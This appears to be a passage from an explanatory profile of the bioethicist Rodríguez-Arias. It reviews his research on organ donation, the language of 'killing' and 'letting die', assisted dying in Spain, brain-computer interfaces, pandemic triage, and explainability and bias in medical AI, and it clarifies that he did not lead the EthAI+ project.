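The students preferred opt-out (an average of 4.41 on a six-point scale) to opt-in (3.39) as a common European policy. The 2019 review had suggested that Europeans tend to prefer opt-in, or a system that makes everyone choose, when surveys offer several options. The sample may explain the difference, since the students were volunteers, mostly aged 20 to 24, and 76% were women. Few people that age have had to decide for a dying parent, and the review gives some reason to think they would be less opposed to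 the family's veto if they had. The survey is much better evidence that educated people misunderstand their own law than of what Europeans want.

Rodríguez-Arias co-wrote a 2022 paper on public views of donation policy in southern Spain, with Gonzalo Díaz-Cobacho as first author. He also co-wrote a 2023 protocol for a study of how donation affects bereaved Spanish families. The University of Granada lists the protocol among his publications.

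Much of this research assumes that trust matters, and people on both sides of the argument over the dead donor rule appeal to it. In *Mapping trust relationships in organ donation and transplantation* (2023), Martínez-López, McLaughlin and colleagues, including Delgado and Rodríguez-Arias, tried to define trust precisely enough to measure it. In their model, a person trusts someone, or an institution, to do a particular thing. A potential donor may trust doctors to try to save their life first, and trust the transplant system to share out organs fairly. The model maps such relationships for donors, families, recipients and health professionals. They concede that there is little evidence that more trust leads to more donation, although distrust is generally associated with less donation. The model is groundwork for a questionnaire and does not test either claim.

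### "Killing" and "letting die"

Opponents of euthanasia often argue that a doctor who withholds or withdraws life support lets the patient die, while a doctor who gives a lethal injection kills. The argument works only if "killing" describes what the doctor did, independently of whether it was wrong.

Hannikainen, Monasterio-Astobiza and Rodríguez-Arias (2020) set out two hypotheses about how people use the terms "killing" and "letting die". On the "commissive" hypothesis, people say "killing" when an action causes death and "letting die" when an omission does. On the "deontic" hypothesis, they say "killing" when the death results from a breach of the doctor's duty, and that duty depends on what the patient wants. The deontic hypothesis comes from the philosophers Bernard Gert, Charles Culver and K. Danner Clouser.

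Rodríguez-Arias, Blanca Rodríguez-López, Aníbal Monasterio-Astobiza and Hannikainen (2020) tested the two against each other in *How Do People Use ‘Killing’, ‘Letting Die’ and Related Bioethical Concepts?*. They recruited 184 medical students and professionals and 122 students from other fields. Everyone read three cases, in which a doctor did not put a patient on a ventilator, took a patient off one, or injected a lethal drug. Half the participants read versions in which the patient wanted this, and the other half read versions in which the patient opposed it. The doctor's actions in each case were the same in both versions.

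Participants then chose between statements about whether the doctor had ended the patient's life or allowed it to end, and whether the doctor or the illness had caused the death. Finally, they chose whether the doctor had killed the patient, let the patient die, or "enabled" the death.

The patient's consent affected participants' answers. When the patient wanted to die, participants tended to name the illness as the cause and to say that the doctor had allowed the death. They tended to name the doctor as the cause, and to say that the doctor had ended the patient's life, when the patient wanted to live. Both health professionals and lay participants showed this pattern, for the injection and for the withheld ventilator. This is evidence against the commissive hypothesis, at least as a full account of how people talk.

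The result doesn't quite fit the view of Gert, Culver and Clouser either. They held that a patient's refusal of treatment changes a doctor's duty but a request for death does not, so a lethal injection would still be killing even if the patient asked for it. In the study, consent also affected how participants judged the injection.

If people call an act killing partly because they already think it wrong, the word is not independent evidence that the act is wrong, and "euthanasia is wrong because it is killing" is close to circular. This seems true of much public argument. But the circularity objection doesn't refute a philosopher who defines killing as causing death by an action and then argues that such acts are worse. That argument needs its own defence, which a study of ordinary usage can neither provide nor refute.

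The study's design also does not fully support its conclusion. The researchers varied the patient's wishes and inferred that moral judgement was driving the choice of words. Fiery Cushman and colleagues had supplied some of the missing evidence in 2008, when they found that people who condemned euthanasia were more likely to say that a doctor had ended a patient's life.

The third option, "enabling", is harder to interpret. Philosophers who use the word as a technical term mean an action that is necessary for a death but not sufficient for it, which fits taking someone off a ventilator but not a lethal injection. Participants often preferred the word when it was offered, and consent affected whether they used it. They may have chosen it because it sounded gentler, in which case it also carries a moral judgement.

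The finding bears on philosophers' methods. In 1975 James Rachels defended euthanasia by comparing a case of killing with an otherwise identical case of letting die and asking whether one seemed worse. Räsänen and Häyry (2024), in *Fifty Years of Killing and Letting Die*, object that Rachels drew the intuition from a case where letting die was plainly wrong and applied it to cases where it is permissible. If moral judgement affects which event people pick as the cause of death, it is risky to apply an intuition from one kind of case to the other. Rodríguez-Arias objects to "irreversible" in the definition of death on similar grounds.

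### Assisted dying in Spain

Spain legalised euthanasia and assisted suicide in 2021. The law covers people with a serious and incurable disease or a serious, chronic and incapacitating condition. A commission must approve each request in advance, whereas in the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg the review comes after the death.

Critics of medical assistance in dying worry that people will request it because they are lonely, feel like a burden or can't get palliative care. In *End-of-Life Narratives of Patients who Request Medical Assistance in Dying*, Vallès-Poch, Parra Jounou and colleagues (2023) proposed to examine these factual claims by asking the patients. Rodríguez-Arias is the last of the nine authors, who also include Delgado, María Victoria Martínez-López and Rosana Triviño-Caballero.

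They planned interviews across Spain from November 2022 to November 2024 with people who had begun a request, whether or not they went through with it. The questions cover the wish to die, family support, experiences of health care, and hopes and fears about the process. They set a minimum of six to ten participants and expected new themes to stop appearing after about fifteen. They describe the study as the first of its kind anywhere, although they based the estimate of fifteen on what they call similar studies.

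Interviews are a good way to learn why people ask to die, but these are less likely to settle whether people are being pressured into it. The team recruits partly through Spain's right-to-die association, and for good ethical reasons it excludes anyone whose vulnerability an interview might worsen. Someone whose family is quietly pushing them towards death is among the least likely to volunteer. Any pressure the interviews reveal will be important, but finding none will be weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

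Rodríguez-Arias addressed another part of the debate in "A Slippery Argument: Ableism in the Debate on Medical Assistance in Dying", a 2023 reply in the *American Journal of Bioethics*. A slippery slope argument is the claim that allowing assisted dying in a few hard cases will lead to allowing it in cases that nobody should accept. Ableism is prejudice against disabled people, including the assumption that their lives are less worth living. Both issues arise under laws like Spain's, because people who are disabled but not dying can qualify. Opponents fear this implies that disabled people's lives matter less. Supporters can answer that refusing disabled people a choice open to other patients also treats them as less than equal.

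### The glossary

Rodríguez-Arias's interest in words has led to a critical glossary of bioethics and the end of life, compiled by INEDyTO. *Bioética y clarificación terminológica* (Espericueta, Ortega Lozano and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote with Díaz-Cobacho, Delgado, Martínez-López and others, describes the method. The editors collected 229 terms from four encyclopedias and two books, grouped them into 113 and chose 39. A specialist wrote a minimal definition of each, eleven members of the group rated how controversial it was, and the team revised the disputed ones until they agreed. The Andalusian Bioethics Committee then reviewed the definitions.

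Each entry separates the definition from the controversies about it, which is difficult when the term itself implies a view. Spain's medical association and its palliative care society reject the phrase "limitation of therapeutic effort" because they think doctors are adapting treatment, not limiting it. They prefer "adequacy". INEDyTO chose "limitation of life-sustaining treatment", reasoning that doctors change the aim from cure to comfort and may work just as hard. Both sides are describing the same decision to stop or withhold treatment.

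Espericueta and colleagues apply the 2020 experiments to the word "euthanasia". They suggest that opponents use it for any conduct they condemn that leads to a patient's death, while supporters use it for any death they consider good. This is plausible but remains a conjecture, because the choices in the experiment concerned killing, allowing and enabling. They also cite a suggestion that the milder phrase "medical assistance in dying" may have made the practice seem ordinary in Canada, where cases rose by more than 30% between 2021 and 2022. Canada also widened eligibility in 2021, which seems a more likely cause of the rise. INEDyTO used "medical assistance in dying" in its own interview protocol.

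All 39 of the glossary's entries are online in a trial version, and more than 40 people have contributed. Readers have asked for four more entries, on fear of death, moral distress, the deliberative process and external pressure. Fourth-year philosophy students at Granada have turned entries into videos of under five minutes, and they told the team that the glossary was easier to follow than books or articles. The legal examples are mostly Spanish. When the team presented the glossary in Costa Rica in November 2024, it learned that some Latin American countries use different terms altogether.

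## What has he written about AI, and who led EthAI+?

Most of Rodríguez-Arias's writing on AI concerns medicine. His main question is whether hospitals may use an algorithm that nobody can explain to help decide who gets a scarce treatment. He came to this question through a project on brain-computer interfaces and then the rationing of care during the pandemic. Francisco Lara, not Rodríguez-Arias, led EthAI+, a Granada project on using AI to improve people's moral reasoning. Neither published list of its team includes Rodríguez-Arias.

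### Brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface records the brain's electrical activity and decodes it into commands, so that a paralysed person can move a cursor, a wheelchair or a robotic arm. The INTERFACES project (2016 to 2018) studied the ethical, legal and social aspects of these devices in Germany, Spain and Canada. Rodríguez-Arias presumably led only the Spanish part. *Ethical, legal and social aspects of brain-computer interfaces*, an account by the Canadian partner, Pragmatic Health Ethics, describes surveys in all three countries, a study of prejudice against people who use the devices, and a workshop in Montréal in May 2018 for patients, engineers, clinicians and scholars.

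*Do Publics Share Experts' Concerns about Brain-Computer Interfaces?* (Sample, Sattler and colleagues, 2020) uses a public survey of 1,403 people to examine whether they share the worries that ethicists write about. Rodríguez-Arias is the fourth of the five authors. The researchers separated concerns about the user as an agent from concerns about consequences, such as new forms of hacking. Women and religious people worried more about both, according to the summary on the Pragmatic Health Ethics site.

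Monasterio Astobiza and Rodríguez Arias Vailhen later published a much smaller Spanish study, *Attitudes about Brain–Computer Interface (BCI) technology among Spanish rehabilitation professionals*. They contacted rehabilitation associations in all 17 of Spain's autonomous communities. Fifteen people completed the 95-question survey, and three of them, two doctors and a physiotherapist, agreed to an interview. Eleven respondents "strongly" or "somewhat" accepted the use of the interfaces in rehabilitation, but the three interviewees were reluctant to use them in their own work. They mentioned their lack of experience, companies profiting from patients' data, and devices that might steer a user's decisions unnoticed.

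The two authors conclude that professionals' attitudes are a barrier to the technology and that education might reduce it. Three interviews can suggest this but are too few to establish it. One interviewee also gave practical reasons for reluctance: the devices were still in development, and patients would find them expensive and technically difficult to obtain. Before the questions, the researchers had also told participants that the interfaces could control military weapons and had a place in transhumanist thought, which may have prompted some of the worries they recorded.

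### Rationing in the pandemic

In spring 2020, demand for intensive-care beds and ventilators in Spain exceeded supply. Hortal-Carmona, Padilla-Bernáldez and colleagues (2021), in *La eficiencia no basta* ("Efficiency is not enough"), compared eleven Spanish guidance documents with five theoretical models, then proposed rules for hospitals, care homes and primary care. According to the contribution statement, Rodríguez-Arias and four others, including Txetxu Ausín and María Teresa López de la Vieja, wrote the ethical foundation and defined the principles and criteria.

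They argue chiefly that efficiency is not a purely medical standard. A hospital that counts years of life treats saving one person who will live forty more years as equal to saving four people who will live ten more each, while a hospital that counts lives prefers to save the four. Medical knowledge can't settle which count is right, so doctors have no special authority to choose between them, and the public should be able to examine the choice. Rodríguez-Arias makes the same complaint about brain death, where he says a moral decision is presented as a medical finding.

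For intensive care, the ten authors would save as many people as possible who have a reasonable life expectancy. They would favour those likely to recover soonest, then the younger of two otherwise similar patients, and draw lots only if everything else is equal. They also want hospitals to tell patients and families the criteria, allow appeals against mistakes and defend their decisions in public. In *Emergencia sanitaria*, López de la Vieja de la Torre and Rodríguez-Arias Vailhen discuss the same difficulty of balancing equity and efficiency.

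Rodríguez-Arias's work on AI began with a BBVA Foundation grant to detect and remove bias in the algorithms used for COVID-19 triage and tracking. The grant funded his most substantial paper on AI, *“Just” accuracy?* (Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues, 2022). The foundation's COVID-19 programme also funded *Ethical assessments and mitigation strategies for biases in AI-systems* (de Manuel, Delgado and colleagues, 2023). The two papers have five authors in common: Rodríguez-Arias, Ausín, Janet Delgado, Iris Parra Jounou and Jon Rueda, who was a doctoral researcher at Granada in 2022.

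### Why explanations might matter for fairness

*“Just” accuracy?* has six authors, with Rodríguez-Arias listed last. The last author can be the senior author or the one who contributed least, and the paper has no statement of who did what.

The paper depends on two terms. Explainability is the degree to which people can be given understandable reasons for an AI system's output. Procedural fairness is fairness in how someone reaches a decision, rather than in its outcome. Tossing a coin to decide which of two equally sick patients gets a hospital bed is procedurally fair, even though one of them loses. A doctor who gives a bed to a patient out of friendship acts unfairly, even if that patient was more likely to live.

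The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When there is too little treatment for everyone who would benefit, justice depends on how a hospital chooses as well as on how much good the treatment does.
2. A fair way of choosing requires reasons that people can examine, safeguards against irrelevant considerations such as ethnicity or address, and someone who answers for the decision.
3. If nobody can tell why a system ranked one patient below another, nobody can check for irrelevant considerations or trace responsibility for a mistake.
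4. An unexplainable system therefore makes the choice less fair, even when its predictions are accurate.

The account of a fair procedure draws on the philosopher Norman Daniels, who argued that people who set health care priorities must publish their reasons and let others challenge them.

Rueda and colleagues take their main example from liver transplants, where prediction methods have become harder to understand as they have grown more complex.

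| Method | What it predicts | What goes in | Can doctors see how much each factor counts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MELD, the standard in most countries | Death while waiting for a liver | Three blood measures from the recipient | Yes |
| Transplant Benefit System, United Kingdom | How long the liver would last in a given recipient | 28 variables, 7 from the donor and 21 from the recipient | Yes, with more effort |
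| Neural networks | Death within 90 days of the transplant | Donor and recipient data in complex combinations | No |

Neural networks match livers to recipients more accurately. Designers can leave out a patient's address, occupation or ethnicity, but other variables may together carry the same information. Nobody can measure how much that information affected the result.

The conclusion is weaker than the paper's full title, which says that procedural fairness "demands" explainability. Rueda and colleagues allow that an accurate but opaque system may be justifiable in some circumstances. They also point out that accuracy and explainability don't always conflict, since some medical systems have achieved satisfactory levels of both. They consider a system with both ideal, and their advice is for hospitals that can't yet get one.

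### Is proven accuracy enough?

Suppose a hospital has one free intensive-care bed and two patients with severe pneumonia, Elena and Tomás. Neither is likely to survive without the bed. A neural network with an excellent record puts Elena's chance of surviving in intensive care at 55% and Tomás's at 63%. The doctors follow the prediction and give Tomás the bed, and Elena dies on the ward.

When her son asks why, the doctors can tell him the two scores and how often the network has been right, but not what lowered his mother's score. It may have been her kidneys, or a pattern in her records typical of people from her poor neighbourhood.

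Rueda and colleagues set out to answer the philosopher Alex John London, who thinks the hospital has given the reason that matters. Doctors have long prescribed aspirin and lithium without fully knowing how they work. They needed good evidence that the drugs did work, and London applies the same standard to AI. His reply is strong, because if the network saved five more people in every hundred such choices than a simple score would, a hospital that chose the score would be letting those five people die in order to give everyone better reasons. Rueda and colleagues accept that patients could complain about that too.

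The comparison with lithium has a weakness, though, because a patient who takes lithium without understanding it is also the one who benefits if it works. In the hospital, Tomás benefits from the network's accuracy and Elena is worse off, so she is owed reasons in a way the lithium patient is not. A defender of accuracy can answer that the better system improved both patients' chances before either fell ill. That is true only if its mistakes don't fall mainly on people like Elena, and her son can't tell whether they do.

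The hospital might be able to find out without looking inside the network. De Manuel and colleagues describe "impact audits", which examine the effects of an algorithm's outputs. An auditor could compare predicted and actual survival among patients from rich and poor neighbourhoods. So the claim that nobody can check an unexplainable system for bias is too strong. But such an audit can't show whether the patients who were refused a bed would have survived with one. It also gives only averages, which wouldn't answer Elena's son's questions about his mother.

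Suppose an explanation showed that the neighbourhood pattern had lowered her score. If the pattern had no real connection with survival, the score was wrong, and correcting it would improve both accuracy and fairness. But poverty damages health, so people from her neighbourhood may really survive less often. The score would then be accurate, and the hospital would have to decide whether to let an existing injustice count against her again. Explainability can reveal that choice, but the hospital still needs a view about equity to make it. Rueda and colleagues recognise that maximising benefit tends to disadvantage old and poor patients.

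Human triage is not very transparent either. Hortal-Carmona and colleagues admit that doctors often ration care for reasons that are hard to state and defend in public. Rueda and colleagues would leave the final decision to people and treat the algorithm's output only as a prediction. That is sensible, but a doctor who can't see what a prediction depends on will have trouble knowing when to override it.

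Explanations may also be unfaithful to the system they describe. Some tools explain a neural network by building a simpler account of it afterwards, which can differ from what the network did. Elena's son might be told that her kidneys were the reason when the neighbourhood pattern was. This is arguably worse than giving him no explanation, because he could examine the false reason and might stop asking.

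The doubt makes Rueda and colleagues' standard harder to meet, but it doesn't refute their argument for explainability, because they mean understanding the system's actual mechanism. A hospital that applied this standard might have to use a simpler model, like the British liver system, and accept some loss of accuracy.

The dispute was still open in 2025. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review from March of that year, includes the objection that justice in health care has required good reasons for decisions and opportunities to challenge them, which hospitals can often provide without explainable tools, but has never required people to know how medical tools work. The review cites the argument about scarce resources in *“Just” accuracy?* against this objection.

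Rueda and colleagues had already conceded part of the point. They say a hospital using an opaque system owes patients an account of why it adopted the system, what precautions it took against bias and which ethical criteria guide the allocation. They think this only partly satisfies the demand for explanation, which seems right. Elena's son could learn why the hospital trusts the network in general, but he would have no way to argue that it was wrong about her.

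They are more accepting of opaque systems that only set the order in which patients get beds, as long as everyone eventually gets one. This is their weakest recommendation, since a patient waiting for a ventilator may die before getting one. Hortal-Carmona, Ausín and Rodríguez-Arias had all signed the 2021 paper, which warns that in health care a delay often amounts to a refusal.

Rueda and colleagues also ask policymakers to pay attention to public opinion, although the evidence they cite gives London some support. In one set of studies, people valued both accuracy and interpretability, but tended to give up interpretability when the two conflicted in decisions about scarce treatments. Most members of two citizens' juries also preferred accuracy for kidney transplants, though they cared more about explanations in criminal justice. Rueda and colleagues reply that a vote can't settle an ethical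 dispute. They still want more research on public opinion, since a system the public rejects could damage trust in transplantation as a whole.

### Bias in COVID-19 systems and the sharing of health data

In a 2023 paper, de Manuel and colleagues looked more closely at where bias comes from. They focused on systems for triage and for predicting patients' risk, and on biases other than racial bias, which had already been studied widely. Their main finding was that developers and regulators had paid too little attention to the social determinants of health, such as income, housing, education and work.

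One example concerns diabetes, which makes severe COVID-19 more likely. An algorithm designed to save the most lives will probably give patients with diabetes lower priority. But some people's diabetes is badly controlled because their community distrusts insulin or because they fast for religious reasons, so a system based only on biology may put whole groups at a disadvantage. As with Elena's neighbourhood, it's unclear what the algorithm should do if the disadvantage also makes survival less likely. The paper doesn't say how many lives a hospital should be willing to lose to correct the disadvantage. It discusses the suggestion that a bias can be good if it reduces unjust differences in health, and calls for more work on "algorithmic affirmative action".

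The authors also review checklists, standards, certificates, toolkits and guidelines for preventing bias. They warn that yes-or-no checklists can make hard ethical questions look like technical ones. They recommend including social scientists and ethicists in development teams and having an independent body review the systems. They favour looking for problems during design as well as auditing finished products. The advice is reasonable, but the paper is a conceptual review and does not test whether any of these measures reduces bias in a working system.

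Rodríguez-Arias is the ninth of eleven authors. According to the contribution statement, de Manuel and Delgado handled the design, tables and figures, and Parra Jounou made the revisions after peer review. All eleven helped write and review the text, and the statement lists no other contribution by Rodríguez-Arias.

His contribution is even harder to judge in a study of health data, where he is the fourteenth of twenty authors. In *Public Preferences for Digital Health Data Sharing*, Biasiotto, Viberg Johansson and colleagues (2023) analysed 5,015 surveys from 12 European countries. Each respondent accepted or rejected sixteen imaginary cases of data sharing, which varied in who collected the data, who would use them and why, whether the person gave consent, and whether a committee reviewed the transfer. Information and consent mattered most overall. Respondents were least willing to accept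 collection by a technology company or use for advertising. The researchers recommend "dynamic consent", which lets people change their choices over time through a digital platform. They included no Eastern European country, so the results don't cover all of Europe.

As of June 2024, the University of Granada's list of his publications included no 2024 titles on AI. In the papers described here, he takes no position on moral enhancement by AI, AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) or catastrophic risk.

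### EthAI+ and the Socratic assistant

EthAI+ examined a different use of AI, which was to make people morally better. Some philosophers have proposed doing this with biotechnology. Lara's group rejected that approach after earlier projects, arguing that changing people's biology without giving them an active part in the process can't properly improve them. According to the University of Granada's site for the project, EthAI+ instead proposed constant dialogue with an AI system, and its basic aim was to study whether such an assistant is technically and ethically feasible.

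Lara and Jan Deckers set out the proposal in 2020, modelling it on Socrates, who taught by asking questions. Rueda (2023) summarises it in *¿Automatizando la mejora moral humana?*. A chatbot would question users about the evidence for a moral judgement, the meaning of their terms and the logic of their argument. It would also make them aware of their limitations and advise them on how to carry out a decision. Someone wondering whether to report a colleague's mistake might be asked what harm they expected, what they meant by loyalty, and whether they would judge a stranger the same way. The user would then decide. Lara and Deckers thought this protected people's autonomy better than earlier proposals, which gave the user a secondary role.

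The grant is recorded on a University of Granada department page titled *Genetic Technologies in Assisted Human Reproduction*, after another project. The page lists Lara as principal investigator, with funding of 23,776 euros and dates of 1 June 2020 to 1 June 2023. The team included Deckers, Rueda, Miguel Moreno, Aníbal Monasterio Astobiza and the Oxford philosopher Julian Savulescu. The Rodríguez on both published lists is Blanca Rodríguez López.

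Lara also led SocrAI3, a separate 45,000-euro grant for work on the same kind of assistant from 2020 to 2023. Rodríguez-Arias was not on its team either, according to the University of Granada's *Proyectos*. AutAI, the successor to EthAI+, runs from 2023 to 2026 under Lara and Rodríguez López. It studies how recommender systems, social robots and virtual reality affect human autonomy. According to the University of Granada's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Autonomy*, AutAI's members include Rueda, Monasterio Astobiza and Rodríguez-Arias's former doctoral student Gonzalo Díaz Cobacho, but not Rodríguez-Arias.

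His documented ties to EthAI+ are through its members and outputs. He and Lara belong to the same department. Rueda was the first author of *“Just” accuracy?*, and Monasterio Astobiza and Rodríguez López worked with Rodríguez-Arias on the experiments about "killing" and "letting die". The EthAI+ site lists two talks based on *“Just” accuracy?*, in April and October 2021, as "Rueda, J. et al.", but the paper's funding statement does not mention EthAI+. The study of rehabilitation professionals lists the EthAI+ grant among its funders, probably because Monasterio Astobiza was on the team.
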